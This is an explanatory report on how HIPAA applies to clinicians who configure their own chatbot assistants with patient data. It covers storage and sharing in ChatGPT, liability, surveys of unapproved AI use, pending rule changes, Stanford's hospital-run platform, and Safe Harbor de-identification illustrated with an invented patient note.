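# Whether health data law can govern clinicians who build their own AI assistants

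## What clinicians are building and what HIPAA regulates

Doctors, nurses and pharmacists can now make their own AI assistants without writing code. They start with a general chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, then give it standing instructions, upload files for it to work from, let it remember earlier conversations, or connect it to other software such as email or a medical record system. A self-built assistant is any AI tool that a clinician has configured in any of these ways. Clinicians usually use these assistants to write letters, patient leaflets and insurance paperwork, and to summarize charts. Most of these tasks go faster when the assistant has real patient data.

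In the United States, the main law on patient data is HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, and the privacy, security and breach rules that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) made under it. HHS wrote most of those rules between 2000 and 2013, with hospitals, insurers and their contractors in mind. The rules may well forbid much of what clinicians now do with chatbots, but whether they change what clinicians do depends partly on how the tools store information.

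### Inside a self-built assistant

ChatGPT is a convenient example because OpenAI documents its storage in some detail and offers clinicians a free version. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, verified US physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists can sign up for it as individuals, and it includes projects, custom GPTs, connected apps and memory. A project is a folder that keeps instructions, files and chats together. A custom GPT is a copy of ChatGPT with its own instructions and reference files.

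The product names are changing, but the parts stay much the same. UMass Chan Medical School listed custom GPTs among real-world uses of AI in a 2026 handout for clinicians. OpenAI is now retiring them, and its *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard date. Their successor is the plugin, a bundle of instructions, reference files and connected apps. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* explains that a user makes one by describing the task in a chat.

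In a hypothetical case, a hospital physician spends an hour a day on discharge letters, the summaries sent to a patient's regular doctor when the patient leaves hospital. The physician pays for a personal ChatGPT Pro account, opens a project and types instructions to write in the physician's style, put the diagnosis first, list every change in medication and stay under one page. The instructions contain no patient data unless the physician pastes in a real letter as an example.

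The physician then uploads 40 past letters as examples. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* lists limits of 40 files per project for Pro subscribers, 25 for Plus subscribers and five for free users. Each letter contains a name, a date of birth, a record number, dates of admission and discharge, diagnoses and drugs. The letters were already in the hospital's record system. The upload puts a second set on OpenAI's servers, under an account that the hospital does not control and probably does not know about.

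The collection grows as the physician uses the assistant. For each new discharge, the physician pastes in the day's notes and asks for a draft letter, and both stay in the project as a saved chat. The physician can also save a good draft as a reference for later letters. At five letters a week, the project gains the details of about 250 more patients in a year, even though the physician never decided to build a patient database.

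Turning on memory adds another kind of copy. ChatGPT's memory draws on past chats, saved files and connected apps to tailor later answers. OpenAI warns in *Memory in ChatGPT* that a saved memory can remain after its chat is deleted, because the two are stored separately. On a personal account with the default setting, chats outside a project can also draw on chats inside it. A detail about a patient with a rare blood disorder could therefore inform an answer in an unrelated conversation months later. A narrower setting, project-only memory, keeps the material inside the project. Neither setting gives the physician a list of what ChatGPT has remembered in the project.

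The third stage is connecting the assistant to the record system, which the physician cannot do alone. Many large US hospitals run records software from Epic, which has a link to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, the link is available only in approved organisational workspaces, not in individual clinician accounts, and hospital administrators must set it up. Each user then signs in with their own Epic account. The link is read-only and opens only charts that the user already has permission to see. In the example, the physician waits until the hospital buys its own ChatGPT workspace, then rebuilds the assistant there with the same 40 letters and connects it to Epic. The assistant can now fetch notes, so the physician no longer has to paste them in. The old project remains in the physician's personal account until the physician deletes it.

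A physician who doesn't want to wait can connect Google Drive and Gmail to a personal account, and many people keep work documents in both. ChatGPT pulls material from any connected app into the chat, may keep some of it in memory, and may use it to word a web search. The app may also receive context from the conversation and from memory, which it handles under its own terms, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*.

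Finally, suppose two junior colleagues ask to use the assistant. If the clinician shares the project, even the lower of the two access levels lets them read its chats, files and instructions. Here that means 40 letters and every draft since, including those about patients the colleagues never treated. The higher level also lets them invite others, and the owner of a personal project can open it to any signed-in ChatGPT user who has the link. Sharing does switch the project to project-only memory, but the leak this closes is smaller than the one sharing opens.

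By this point, one patient's details may be stored in half a dozen places, and no single action deletes them all. The list below is based on OpenAI's help pages, including *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

| Where the details sit | What removes them |
|---|---|
| Letter in the project's files | Deleting the file or the project |
| Separate copy of that letter in the account's file library | Deleting it in the library; deleting the chat or project leaves it there |
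| Chat with pasted notes and a draft | Deleting the chat or the project |
| Saved memory | Deleting the memory, and also the chat where the detail first appeared |
| Material that a connected app supplied to a chat | Deleting the chat; disconnecting the app only stops further access |
| Material that an outside app received | Whatever that app's own terms provide |
| Chats that a colleague copied out on leaving a shared project | Action by the colleague |

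When a user deletes content in ChatGPT itself, OpenAI schedules it for permanent removal within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations. OpenAI may also use content from personal accounts to train its models unless the user has turned that setting off. It does not train on content from the clinician version or, by default, from hospital workspaces.

### What HIPAA covers

HIPAA applies to certain organisations and to the information they hold. The HHS *Summary of the HIPAA Privacy Rule* explains who is covered, what information the rule protects, and when an organisation may use or disclose it.

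HIPAA binds covered entities, which are health plans, clearinghouses (firms that convert billing data between formats), and providers that bill electronically. Nearly every US hospital is a covered entity. HIPAA also binds business associates, the outside firms that create, receive, keep or transmit patient data on a covered entity's behalf. It protects health information that someone could link to a person and that a covered entity or its business associate holds, which is called protected health information (PHI). A diagnosis in one of the physician's 40 letters is PHI because it comes from the hospital's records, but HIPAA doesn't cover the same diagnosis if a patient types it into a personal ChatGPT account.

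HIPAA then separates use from disclosure. An organisation uses PHI when its own people share, examine, apply or analyse it internally. It discloses PHI when it releases the information to anyone outside, or gives an outsider access. Had the physician reread the 40 letters at a hospital desk to work out a better template, that would have been a use. Uploading them to OpenAI is a disclosure. To the physician the two may feel identical, since in both cases someone is sitting at a screen trying to write better letters, and chatbots look more like word processors than like other companies. A good deal of the trouble with self-built assistants starts from this mismatch. (Disclosure to a vendor can be lawful if the right contract is in place.)

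Three sets of rules build on these concepts. The Privacy Rule governs PHI in any form, including speech and paper. The Congressional Research Service, in *The HIPAA Privacy Rule*, groups its requirements into limits on use and disclosure, rights for patients, and administrative duties such as staff training. The rule allows many uses and disclosures without asking the patient, especially for treatment, payment and running the organisation. Writing a discharge letter clearly counts as treatment, so the assistant's purpose is lawful, but that does not by itself make the upload lawful.

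The Security Rule covers only electronic PHI and requires administrative, physical and technical safeguards. The administrative safeguards include analysing the risks to every system that holds this data, which a hospital cannot do for a project it doesn't know about. The Breach Notification Rule requires a covered entity to tell affected patients and HHS when an impermissible use or disclosure amounts to a breach, and to tell the media too if the breach is large.

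The Office for Civil Rights (OCR), part of HHS, interprets and enforces all three. It investigates complaints and breach reports, negotiates settlements and can impose fines. It cannot see a hospital's daily network traffic, let alone a physician's phone, so it mostly learns of a violation when somebody reports one.

### How common unapproved use is

Nobody seems to have counted self-built assistants. Surveys instead measure "shadow AI", the use at work of any AI tool that the employer has not authorised. This includes a nurse who once asked ChatGPT about a drug interaction as well as the physician with 40 letters on file.

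The most quoted figures come from Wolters Kluwer Health's *Shadow AI*, an online survey of 518 full-time health workers in December 2025. Of these, 40% had come across an unapproved AI tool in their organisation but had not used it, and another 17% had used one. Almost half of the users wanted to work faster, and about a third said that their employer offered no approved tool or that the approved one could not do the job. Among users, 26% of providers and 10% of administrators cited curiosity as a reason.

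These numbers have several limits. Wolters Kluwer Health sells clinical AI, and its report closes by promoting it. More than half of the sample, 262 people, were administrators. Among the 256 providers, 15%, or roughly 38 people, admitted to unapproved use, compared with 19% of administrators, according to Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*. One respondent in ten had used an unapproved tool for direct patient care. People also tend to under-report breaking rules, so the 17% figure could be low. The same report cites a different survey in which 58% of frontline health system staff had used free, generic AI tools for work in the previous month. Much of the gap between 17% and 58% may come from the wording of the questions, since free tools are not always forbidden.

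*Assessment of Non-Institutional AI Tool Usage Among Clinicians* (Pungitore and Mosier, 2026) provides an independent but weak figure for 2026. It surveyed medical students, doctors and advanced practice staff at the University of Arizona's Tucson medical school and its partner hospital in May and June about AI tools that the institution does not provide, manage or govern. Of 44 respondents, 43 had used one for work in the past six months. More than 60% had used AI for emails, and a similar share for letters and reports, which is close to the discharge-letter case. But the invitation went to about 2,000 people and only 2.2% responded, so AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. The survey establishes only that at least 2% of those invited had used such tools, and it did not ask what data they entered.

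A Swedish study has a far better response rate, about 64%, but older data. Petersson and Holmén (2026), in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, analysed free-text answers from a survey of 357 physicians in December 2023 and January 2024. The respondents described using unauthorised tools for second opinions, rare cases, documentation and messages to patients. Rader and Brownstein (2026), in a commentary on the study titled *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, note that many used personal devices and accounts. The study is good evidence of what physicians want the tools for, but it cannot give a rate for the United States three years later.

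The closest measure of how often healthcare staff build AI tools, rather than just use them, comes from a survey of 151 healthcare leaders by Paubox, a company that sells secure email to healthcare organisations. *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the results, which were published in November. Seven in ten leaders had found an AI-built tool handling patient data without the knowledge of their IT or security staff. These tools were scripts, automations and integrations that employees had made with AI coding assistants, so they are similar to the discharge-letter assistant but not quite the same. Yet nearly nine in ten leaders said that their security or compliance teams check such code before use in most or all cases. Both findings can be true, because reviewers see only the code that people submit. *Most health systems deploy AI tools without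 formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) reports another vendor's survey, by the digital identity company Imprivata, in which nearly three-quarters of healthcare organisations at least sometimes deployed AI tools or agents without that approval.

In Healthcare Brew's *'Shadow AI' continues to lurk in healthcare settings*, Jessica Lamb, a healthcare partner at the consultancy McKinsey, says unapproved AI use is "much less of a problem now" because most organisations have their own language model and clearer guidance on it. That is plausible for clinicians who only wanted a chatbot, but it applies less to those who build their own assistants. A physician can still upload 40 letters to an approved workspace and share them with the wrong people, and the personal project from last year is still there. On the present evidence, unapproved use is common enough that a large hospital should assume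 it has some, but the share that involves a standing store of patient files is unknown.

### What it would take to govern this

A law can prohibit something for decades with little effect. Four conditions must hold for a HIPAA rule to govern what the physician does with the 40 letters.

1. **The rule reaches the act.** It must apply to this information, in this person's hands, at the moment of upload, and it must put a duty on somebody.
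2. **The rule tells the builder what to do.** A physician at the end of a shift has to be able to work out which letters may go in, what to strip from them first, and which account to use. An instruction to act reasonably does not answer any of that.
3. **Someone can detect a violation.** If the upload happens at home from a personal laptop, the hospital may have no trace of it beyond the opening of 40 charts that the physician had every right to open.
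4. **Detection has consequences.** They must fall on someone who could have acted differently, and they must be likely enough or heavy enough to matter beforehand.

Which conditions matter most depends on the clinician. A conscientious clinician may need only the first two, because that person will follow a clear rule whether or not anyone is watching. This may describe some of the 40% in the Wolters Kluwer survey who encountered an unapproved tool and did not use it, though the published results do not give their reasons. For a clinician who knows the rule and finds it a nuisance, the last two matter most. They can partly substitute for each other, since a small chance of losing a job may deter as well as a large chance of a reprimand. The second condition is the hardest to do without. If physicians cannot tell which uploads the rule forbids, a heavier penalty does not help them choose,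 and they will probably either avoid the tools altogether or use them without telling anyone.

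## Who answers in law: the clinician or the hospital

HIPAA puts nearly all of its duties on organisations. If a physician uploads 40 discharge letters to a personal ChatGPT account, the hospital has to explain the upload to OCR, even though the physician chose the tool and wrote its instructions. HIPAA defines a covered entity's workforce as everyone who works under its direct control, including residents, students and volunteers as well as employees. It treats what they do with PHI at work as the entity's own conduct.

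That arrangement made sense when hospitals chose the software and staff used what they were given. When a clinician builds an assistant, the clinician makes the decisions but the hospital answers for them in law, and each may be unaware of the other's plans. How much this matters depends on who builds the assistant.

### Four builders

The physician is usually a hospital employee. The hospital would probably have a poor defence if it argued that the physician ignored its policy against chatbots. A covered entity is liable for violations by its agents, including its workforce, when they act within the scope of their work. HHS explained in 2013, while discussing contractors, that an agent can disregard a specific instruction and still be within that scope. Discharge letters are clearly part of the physician's work. The hospital would have a better argument if the physician had taken the letters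 to develop a product for sale.

The physician can still face penalties. HIPAA requires the hospital to discipline staff who break its privacy policies, federal criminal law applies to individuals who knowingly disclose PHI unlawfully, and licensing boards can also discipline physicians. But the hospital is responsible for routine duties, such as analysing risks and controlling access.

Many doctors who work in a hospital are not its employees. An anaesthetist, for example, may belong to a separate medical group that bills under its own name. The group is then a covered entity itself and answers for the anaesthetist's upload, although the letters came from the hospital's records and the patients will probably complain to the hospital.

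A solo family doctor who bills insurers electronically is the covered entity under HIPAA. This doctor has to analyse the risks, write the policies and act as both privacy official and security official, and can accept a vendor's contract without asking anyone. HIPAA applies more directly to this doctor than to any other clinician who builds an assistant, yet this doctor has the least help and no compliance office to catch a misreading of the rules. The EHR Association, a trade group for makers of medical record software, points out in *The Security Snooze Button* (2026) that smaller organisations may have only a handful of staff, sometimes with nobody dedicated to security.

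HIPAA may not apply to a cash-only practitioner. HHS describes the providers it regulates as "most health care providers", and the exceptions are those who never send certain standard transactions electronically, chiefly insurance claims and eligibility checks. For example, a psychiatrist might take a card payment after each session and give patients a paper receipt to send to their own insurers. Using email or an electronic record system would not bring this practice under HIPAA, but sending a single electronic claim would, even through a billing service. HIPAA would then protect every patient's records.

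If HIPAA doesn't cover the psychiatrist, uploading 40 letters doesn't violate it, even if some of them came from a hospital that HIPAA does cover. The psychiatrist is still subject to state confidentiality law and the licensing board. The Federal Trade Commission Act, a general consumer protection law, forbids deceptive statements about what a business does with health data. A psychiatrist whose website promises that records never leave the practice could violate that law by uploading the letters.

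The last builder is a clinician who sells the assistant to others, and the seller's obligations under HIPAA depend on what is sold. If buyers get a page of instructions to paste into their own accounts, the seller never receives their patients' data, and HIPAA does not bind the seller in that role. If buyers' notes pass through an account or server that the seller runs, the seller becomes a business associate of every practice that subscribes. The seller is then directly liable under the Security Rule and needs a contract with each customer and another with the company that supplies the model. A clinician could become a business associate simply by offering to host the tool for buyers who found it hard to set up.

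A seller who includes the 40 letters in the product as examples is also selling 40 patients' records. HIPAA requires anyone it binds to get each patient's authorisation before selling PHI.

### Are the old letters treatment, operations or research?

Where HIPAA applies, the Privacy Rule prohibits using or disclosing PHI without the patient's authorisation, except for treatment, payment or health care operations, or under another express exception (law firm Groom Law Group, *Reproductive Health Care New HIPAA Restrictions Compliance Checklist*, 2024).

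The permission in 45 CFR 164.506, a federal regulation, covers an organisation's own treatment, payment and operations, and disclosure to another provider for treatment. An organisation may disclose information for another organisation's operations only if both have or had a relationship with the patient, the information concerns that relationship, and the purpose is on a short list that includes quality improvement and training.

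A neighbouring section, 45 CFR 164.501, defines the terms. Treatment means providing, coordinating or managing health care, including consultations between providers about a patient. Payment covers billing and the insurance paperwork that many clinicians would like an assistant to write. Health care operations covers many activities that keep the organisation running, including quality improvement, staff training, audits and general administration. Research means a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. The permission in 164.506 does not cover research, so a researcher who wants identifiable records normally needs the patients' authorisation or a waiver from a review board.

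Pasting in a patient's notes from today to write their letter counts as treatment. Uploading the 40 old letters is harder to classify as treatment, because those patients went home months ago and don't benefit from it.

There is a reasonable argument that reusing the old letters is also treatment. HHS says in its published answers about the Privacy Rule that a doctor may disclose one patient's information to treat another, and gives the example of a patient's relative. But a family history can change a relative's diagnosis, whereas the physician wants the assistant to copy the order and tone of the old letters, which it could learn about as well from forty invented ones.

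The permission for operations fits better. A hospital that studies its old discharge letters to write clearer ones is improving quality, and it can do that without asking the patients. But the permission covers only the hospital's own operations, and a project in a private account that no manager knows about looks more like one physician's personal shortcut. While the physician stays in the job, the distinction is probably a technicality, since the letters the project produces are hospital letters.

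Whether the clinician or the hospital answers in law becomes a practical question when the physician moves to a hospital across town and keeps using the project. The first hospital's records then support the second hospital's work. Most of the 40 patients have probably never been treated at the second hospital, so the permission for another organisation's operations does not cover them. Only the treatment argument, which is strained, could justify the reuse.

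The same letters become research material if the physician sets out to learn whether assistants of this kind reduce readmissions in general. A plan to publish suggests this aim, though hospitals also publish quality improvement work. The distinction depends on the project's design. Counting corrections to the drafts in order to improve the instructions is quality improvement. A physician who recruits three other hospitals for a comparison is almost certainly doing research, and needs the authorisations or the waiver before entering the records.

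For a physician who stays at the same hospital, the purpose is probably lawful. Whether that purpose counts as treatment or operations affects how much data the physician may put into the assistant. But the hospital still needs a vendor agreement with OpenAI, and a physician usually has no authority to sign one on the hospital's behalf.

### Security duties for a tool nobody reported

The Security Rule applies to electronic PHI whatever the technology, though it does not mention chatbots. Its most important duties for a self-built assistant are risk analysis, access control, audit logs and training.

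HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) proposes amendments to the rule, but it also explains what HHS thinks the existing rule requires. An organisation must do a risk analysis before it adopts a new technology. For an AI tool, the analysis must cover the type and amount of patient data the tool can access, who receives that data and who gets the output.

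The hospital might take an hour to record what is in the project, which apps are connected and who shares it, but it needs the physician there to supply that information.

Access control means that only authorised people and programs can open the data, each under their own identity. The hospital must also end a person's access when they leave. It can close the physician's login to the record system on the last day of work, but not a personal ChatGPT account. The letters and any shared copies therefore remain available to someone who no longer has any right to see them.

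Audit logs have the same problem. The rule requires mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic PHI. The hospital's record system logs each chart the physician opens. But if the physician then pastes the text into an assistant in a browser at home, no hospital log shows which paragraphs the physician pasted, what the assistant produced or whether a colleague later opened the project.

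Training is the one duty that can affect what a physician does at home, because it changes what the physician knows. The Security Rule requires a training programme for the whole workforce, and the Privacy Rule requires training in the organisation's own privacy policies. Neither specifies what to teach about chatbots. A slide may correctly tell staff not to share patient data with unauthorised parties, but a physician who thinks of ChatGPT as a word processor will not realise that this covers uploading letters to it. A useful lesson would explain that past letters contain PHI, that using them in a personal project is an outside disclosure, and which account to use instead.

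A hospital cannot assess a tool it does not know exists, but it can assess the likelihood that such tools exist. HHS lists protection against "reasonably anticipated impermissible uses or disclosures" among the rule's basic requirements, along with ensuring that the workforce complies. After the past year's surveys, a large hospital would struggle to say that it did not anticipate unapproved AI use. In March, the trade magazine Physicians Practice (2026) argued that practices should include generative AI, such as ChatGPT, in their yearly risk analysis.

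A hospital can block chatbot sites on its network, scan for large uploads, and ask departments what they use. Staff can still reach blocked sites from a phone on a mobile connection. Asking is cheaper and probably finds more, provided that staff answer honestly. They have a reason not to, because HIPAA requires the hospital to apply sanctions for violations, so it cannot promise a complete amnesty. The hospital also has some reason to ask vaguely, because once it learns of an upload it may have to treat it as a breach. It still has the legal duty even if the physician never admits the upload.

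Certificates do not solve this either. In April 2026 OCR released a video on risk management, and Carrington Coleman's *Wade's Health Law Highlights for June 2, 2026* (2026), a law firm's digest, reports that outside certifications and "HIPAA compliant" attestations do not satisfy the duty. The hospital can learn something about a vendor from a badge on its website, but nothing about the 40 letters or the colleagues who can read them.

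### The proposed technology inventory

An obvious remedy is to make hospitals keep an inventory of where patient data is held. The law firm Bradley notes in its *Top 10 takeaways from the new HIPAA security rule NPRM* (2025) that the current Security Rule does not expressly require one. HHS agrees, but says a proper risk analysis already depends on an inventory, since an organisation cannot judge the risks to patient data without knowing where the data is.

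The proposal would write this into the rule. OCR issued it on 27 December 2024, and the official version followed on 6 January 2025. Organisations would have to keep a written inventory of their technology and a map of how electronic PHI moves through their systems. They would have to update both at least every 12 months and whenever a change in their operations might affect the data. HHS wrote that it would expect the inventory to include AI software that creates, receives, keeps, transmits or interacts with electronic PHI.

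Other parts of the proposal would leave organisations much less discretion. Some current safeguards are "addressable", so an organisation may forgo one if it documents why the safeguard is unreasonable for it and adopts an alternative where reasonable. The proposal would make nearly all safeguards mandatory, including encryption, and add a yearly compliance audit.

An inventory would help most with tools that already have an official owner. A hospital that buys a ChatGPT workspace would list it, which would prompt somebody to ask what data goes into it. But HHS refers to AI "software", which suggests one entry for ChatGPT rather than one for each assistant that clinicians build inside it. Two hundred physicians could have 200 projects under that one entry, some with no patient data and others with years of letters. Personal accounts would appear only if their owners reported them.

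HHS also seems to have had organisations in mind as builders, rather than individual clinicians. It observed that organisations trying new technologies "generally have separate departments that research, develop, test, and deploy" them, and it suggested adding privacy and security experts to those departments. That advice is sensible for a hospital's innovation office, but the discharge-letter assistant has no such department to support it.

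The proposal has not become law. It drew more than 4,700 comments, according to the EHR Association, and many objected to the cost. HHS had estimated $9 billion in the first year and about $6 billion in each of the next four, and calculated that the changes would pay for themselves if they cut the number of people affected by breaches by 7% to 16%. Commenters thought these estimates were far too low. HHS had allowed two hours for a yearly compliance audit, while the EHR Association put the total compliance work for a single record-software developer at more than 12,700 hours. The association has an interest in lighter duties for its members, but two hours looks optimistic for an audit of a hospital's entire security programme.

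In mid-2026 HHS moved its target for a final HIPAA Security Rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the project as a long-term action. Alston & Bird's *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027* (2026) concludes that a final rule in some form remains likely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) predicts that HHS will keep only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones that reduce risk most. HHS might keep the proposed inventory, since it regards an inventory as part of an existing duty. As late as 4 November, the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) treated both a final rule and a fresh proposal as possible. Meanwhile, the existing Security Rule remains in force.

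HHS did finish a different revision, to the Privacy Rule, in November 2026. Its best-known change cuts the deadline for answering patients who ask for their own records from 30 days to 15, with compliance due by 19 July 2027, according to Gayed (2026) in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*. *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (Hughes, 2026) reports that OCR's director, Paula Stannard, also expects the rule to improve data sharing and care coordination. Neither aim has much to do with whether a physician may put old letters into a chatbot.

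### What OCR has said about AI

Stannard addressed AI at the National HIPAA Summit, held from 7 to 10 April 2026. *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026), an account by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that she wanted organisations to apply the Security Rule to AI as they would to any other technology. OCR named three risks: data leakage; data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data that an AI system learns from or relies on; and the exposure of PHI to a vendor without a business associate agreement, which happens when the physician uses a personal account.

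OCR also said it would widen its enforcement from organisations that fail to analyse their risks to include those that analyse them but lack a detailed plan for managing them. This puts a hospital at risk of enforcement if it writes "staff may be using unapproved AI" in a risk analysis and then does nothing about it.

Applying the rule to AI like any other technology is a sound reading of the law, and it removes the excuse that HIPAA predates chatbots. It gives clinicians very little practical guidance, though. A compliance officer can turn it into a risk analysis and access controls, but a nurse can't use it to work out whether last month's patient leaflets may go into a chatbot.

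As of early December 2026, OCR does not appear to have filled the gap with HIPAA guidance devoted to AI. HHS's index of Privacy Rule guidance, last reviewed on the day the summit opened, has entries on telehealth, website tracking, workplace wellness programmes and court orders that restrict access to firearms, but none on AI. OCR has issued a formal letter about AI in health care, but the letter concerns discrimination under the Affordable Care Act, according to Paubox's *Where to get reliable information on AI and HIPAA*.

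Hospitals have noticed the lack of help. HHS asked the health sector for views on AI, and its leaders said in June that respondents wanted support with governance and help evaluating tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*). A large hospital can hire lawyers to work out the answers in the meantime, but a solo practitioner with a free ChatGPT account is unlikely to do so.

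### Stanford's alternative

A hospital can avoid much of this by running the AI itself. Stanford Health Care launched its ChatEHR assistant in the summer of 2025, and its builders described the design in Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025). Clinicians open ChatEHR inside Epic, the hospital's record system, and ask questions about a patient's chart in ordinary language. They can narrow the dates and types of record first.

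The assistant takes the user's identity and the current patient from the record system, so the clinician needs no separate account and does not have to paste anything in. One service fetches current data from the chart, and another, called the router, chooses a model for each query. The router sends every language model request through a gateway hosted by Stanford, whichever company made the model. The gateway checks authorisation and monitors use, and the router keeps the logs.

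This meets the Security Rule duties much better than the personal project does. Stanford knows that the tool exists and can analyse its risks once for the whole platform. When a physician leaves, closing the hospital login also closes the assistant. Stanford has logs to search if someone later asks what happened to a patient's data. The design also makes it easier to add outside vendors' tools while keeping identifiable patient data inside the enterprise, which Stanford gives as an aim for the platform's next stage.

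All of this took considerable work. The team first used a reporting database that updated only nightly, then tried to combine it with live messages from hospital systems and found the mixture hard to maintain. It settled on FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records, but reports that making this fast and complete enough still took significant engineering. The article credits nearly 30 people. A small rural hospital could not do the same, but it could get part of the benefit by buying a ChatGPT workspace with administrative controls.

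A clinician who uses the hospital's platform instead of building an assistant gives up a good deal. The discharge-letter assistant worked because the physician could add 40 examples on a Sunday afternoon, see what went wrong and rewrite the instructions. ChatEHR's chat starts from one patient's chart, and the platform picks the model. Stanford says that clinicians are proposing new automations, but proposing one to a technology team is much slower than building it. Researchers also study anonymised logs of the physician's conversations with the tool. The physician cannot take the tool to the next job, which is a clear advantage for the hospital because the patient data stays behind too.

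How much the lost freedom matters depends on what clinicians wanted. Someone who only needed a quick summary of a long chart is probably better off with ChatEHR, which has current data and doesn't require pasting. A physician who wants letters in a particular style may find that it meets only part of the need. A hospital platform helps the people in the Wolters Kluwer Health survey who had no approved tool. To help those whose approved tool couldn't do what they needed, the hospital has to let clinicians adapt the platform, for example by saving their own instructions and a few example letters, and then keep track of what they put in it.

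## Removing the 18 identifiers

A physician who cannot sign a contract with OpenAI and does not want to wait for a hospital platform can instead remove patients' identifying information from the letters. HIPAA does not restrict health information that no longer identifies anyone. The physician could put 40 properly de-identified letters into a personal account, share them with colleagues and take them to the next job without breaking HIPAA, though the hospital's own policy may be stricter.

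There are two lawful ways to de-identify a letter. Expert Determination requires a qualified person to analyse the risk and document the result, which suits a research department better than a physician who wants shorter letters quickly. Under Safe Harbor, the physician needs no expert but must remove 18 kinds of identifier and have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.

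### The list and its fine print

The list is in 45 CFR 164.514(b)(2). The wording in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, the government's online edition of its regulations, was current in July 2026. The November revision of the Privacy Rule had other aims, so Safe Harbor probably reads the same. It covers identifiers of the patient and of the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

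1. Names
2. Places smaller than a state, including street, city, county and most ZIP codes
3. Dates more specific than a year, and ages over 89
4. Telephone numbers
5. Fax numbers
6. Email addresses
7. Social Security numbers
8. Medical record numbers
9. Health plan member numbers
10. Account numbers
11. Certificate and licence numbers
12. Vehicle identifiers, including number plates
13. Device identifiers and serial numbers
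14. Web addresses
15. IP addresses
16. Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voice prints
17. Full-face photographs and comparable images
18. Any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

Dates cause the most work. Under the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR)'s *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), only the year may stay in the dates of blood tests, birth, admission, discharge and death. Ages up to 89 may stay, but older ages must be recorded as "90 or older", and any year that reveals such an age must be removed. In OCR's example, a patient born in 1910 received care in 2010, so the record should give the year of birth as "on or before 1920".

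The first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area that shares them. Otherwise they become 000. OCR lists 17 prefixes whose areas had 20,000 or fewer people in the 2000 census, and tells organisations to check for newer figures.

Shortened identifiers, such as a patient's initials or the last four digits of a Social Security number, still count as identifiers. The physician can replace an identifier with a label or a pseudonym instead of leaving a gap in the text (Network for Public Health Law, 2020). The physician can also number the letters and keep a private key that matches each number to a patient, provided that the numbers are not derived from anything about the patient.

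Actual knowledge, the last condition, means clear and direct knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. The HHS Office for Civil Rights gives four examples: a record that mentions a patient's job as former president of the state university, a recipient who would recognise a relative in the data, a multiple birth that the hospital knows was in the news, and a recipient who is known to have a means of identifying patients. Having read studies about re-identification does not count as actual knowledge. The test is easy for a data office that has never met the patients, but harder for the physician who treated them and may remember which one was in the local paper.

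The HHS Office for Civil Rights posts the guidance with a disclaimer that it lacks the force of law. But the same office enforces the rule, so a hospital would be unwise to ignore the guidance.

### A worked note

This invented note describes a patient in a small Vermont town. It is shorter than most real ones.

> Margaret Doyle, DOB 6/12/1934, age 91, MRN 4471902. Lives with her son Tom at 14 Mill Road, VT 05905; his cell is 802-555-0142. Retired principal of Hartsfield High, where she started teaching in 1955. Fell on the way home from Town Meeting. Admitted 3/3/2026 with a right hip fracture. Apixaban stopped 3/3. Hip repaired 3/5 by Dr. Osei. Apixaban restarted 3/7. Hgb 7.4 on 3/8, one unit of blood given. Pacemaker (serial PX20931) checked 3/9. Discharged 3/11. Peg will need a repeat blood count on 3/14.

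In about a minute, a hurried clinician deletes the patient's full name, date of birth, record number, street address and phone number, then trims the ZIP code to 059, half-remembering that three digits are allowed. The note now looks anonymous, but it still contains 16 identifiers, half of them dates.

| Left in the note | What Safe Harbor requires | Why it is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Eight dates, from 3/3/2026 to 3/14 | Keep only "2026" | They look like clinical facts |
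| Age 91 | "90 or older" | An age of 89 could have stayed |
| Started teaching in 1955 | Delete the year | It implies that she is over 89 |
| Town Meeting | Delete | Vermont towns traditionally hold it on the first Tuesday in March, so it dates the fall |
| ZIP prefix 059 | Change to 000 | It is one of the 17 prefixes on OCR's list |
| Tom | "Her son" | He is not the patient |
| Hartsfield High | Delete | It is an employer's name |
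| Peg | "The patient" | It is a nickname, far from the full name |
| Pacemaker serial number | Delete | It looks like a technical detail |

Dr. Osei can stay, because Safe Harbor does not cover the names of clinicians. After a careful second pass, the note reads:

> The patient is aged 90 or older, a retired high school principal who lives with her son in Vermont. She fell on the way home and was admitted in 2026 with a right hip fracture. Apixaban was stopped before Dr. Osei repaired her hip and restarted afterward. Her hemoglobin was 7.4, and she received one unit of blood. Her pacemaker was checked, and she was discharged. She will need a repeat blood count.

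Her old job is still there. "Retired high school principal" is vaguer than "former president of the state university", but Vermont cannot have many over the age of 89. If the physician realises that half the county would recognise her, the job has to go too. (Whether a stranger could work out who she is from the rest is a separate problem, and a worse one for patients with rare diseases.)

The note has also lost some useful medical information. In the original, the hospital stopped apixaban, a blood thinner, two days before the operation and restarted it two days after. The low haemoglobin reading came the day after the restart. Her regular doctor would want to know that timing, because she may have been bleeding. The stripped note keeps the order of events but not the gaps between them, so the low reading could have come one day or ten days after the restart. The note also no longer gives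 a date for the repeat blood count, which somebody has to arrange.

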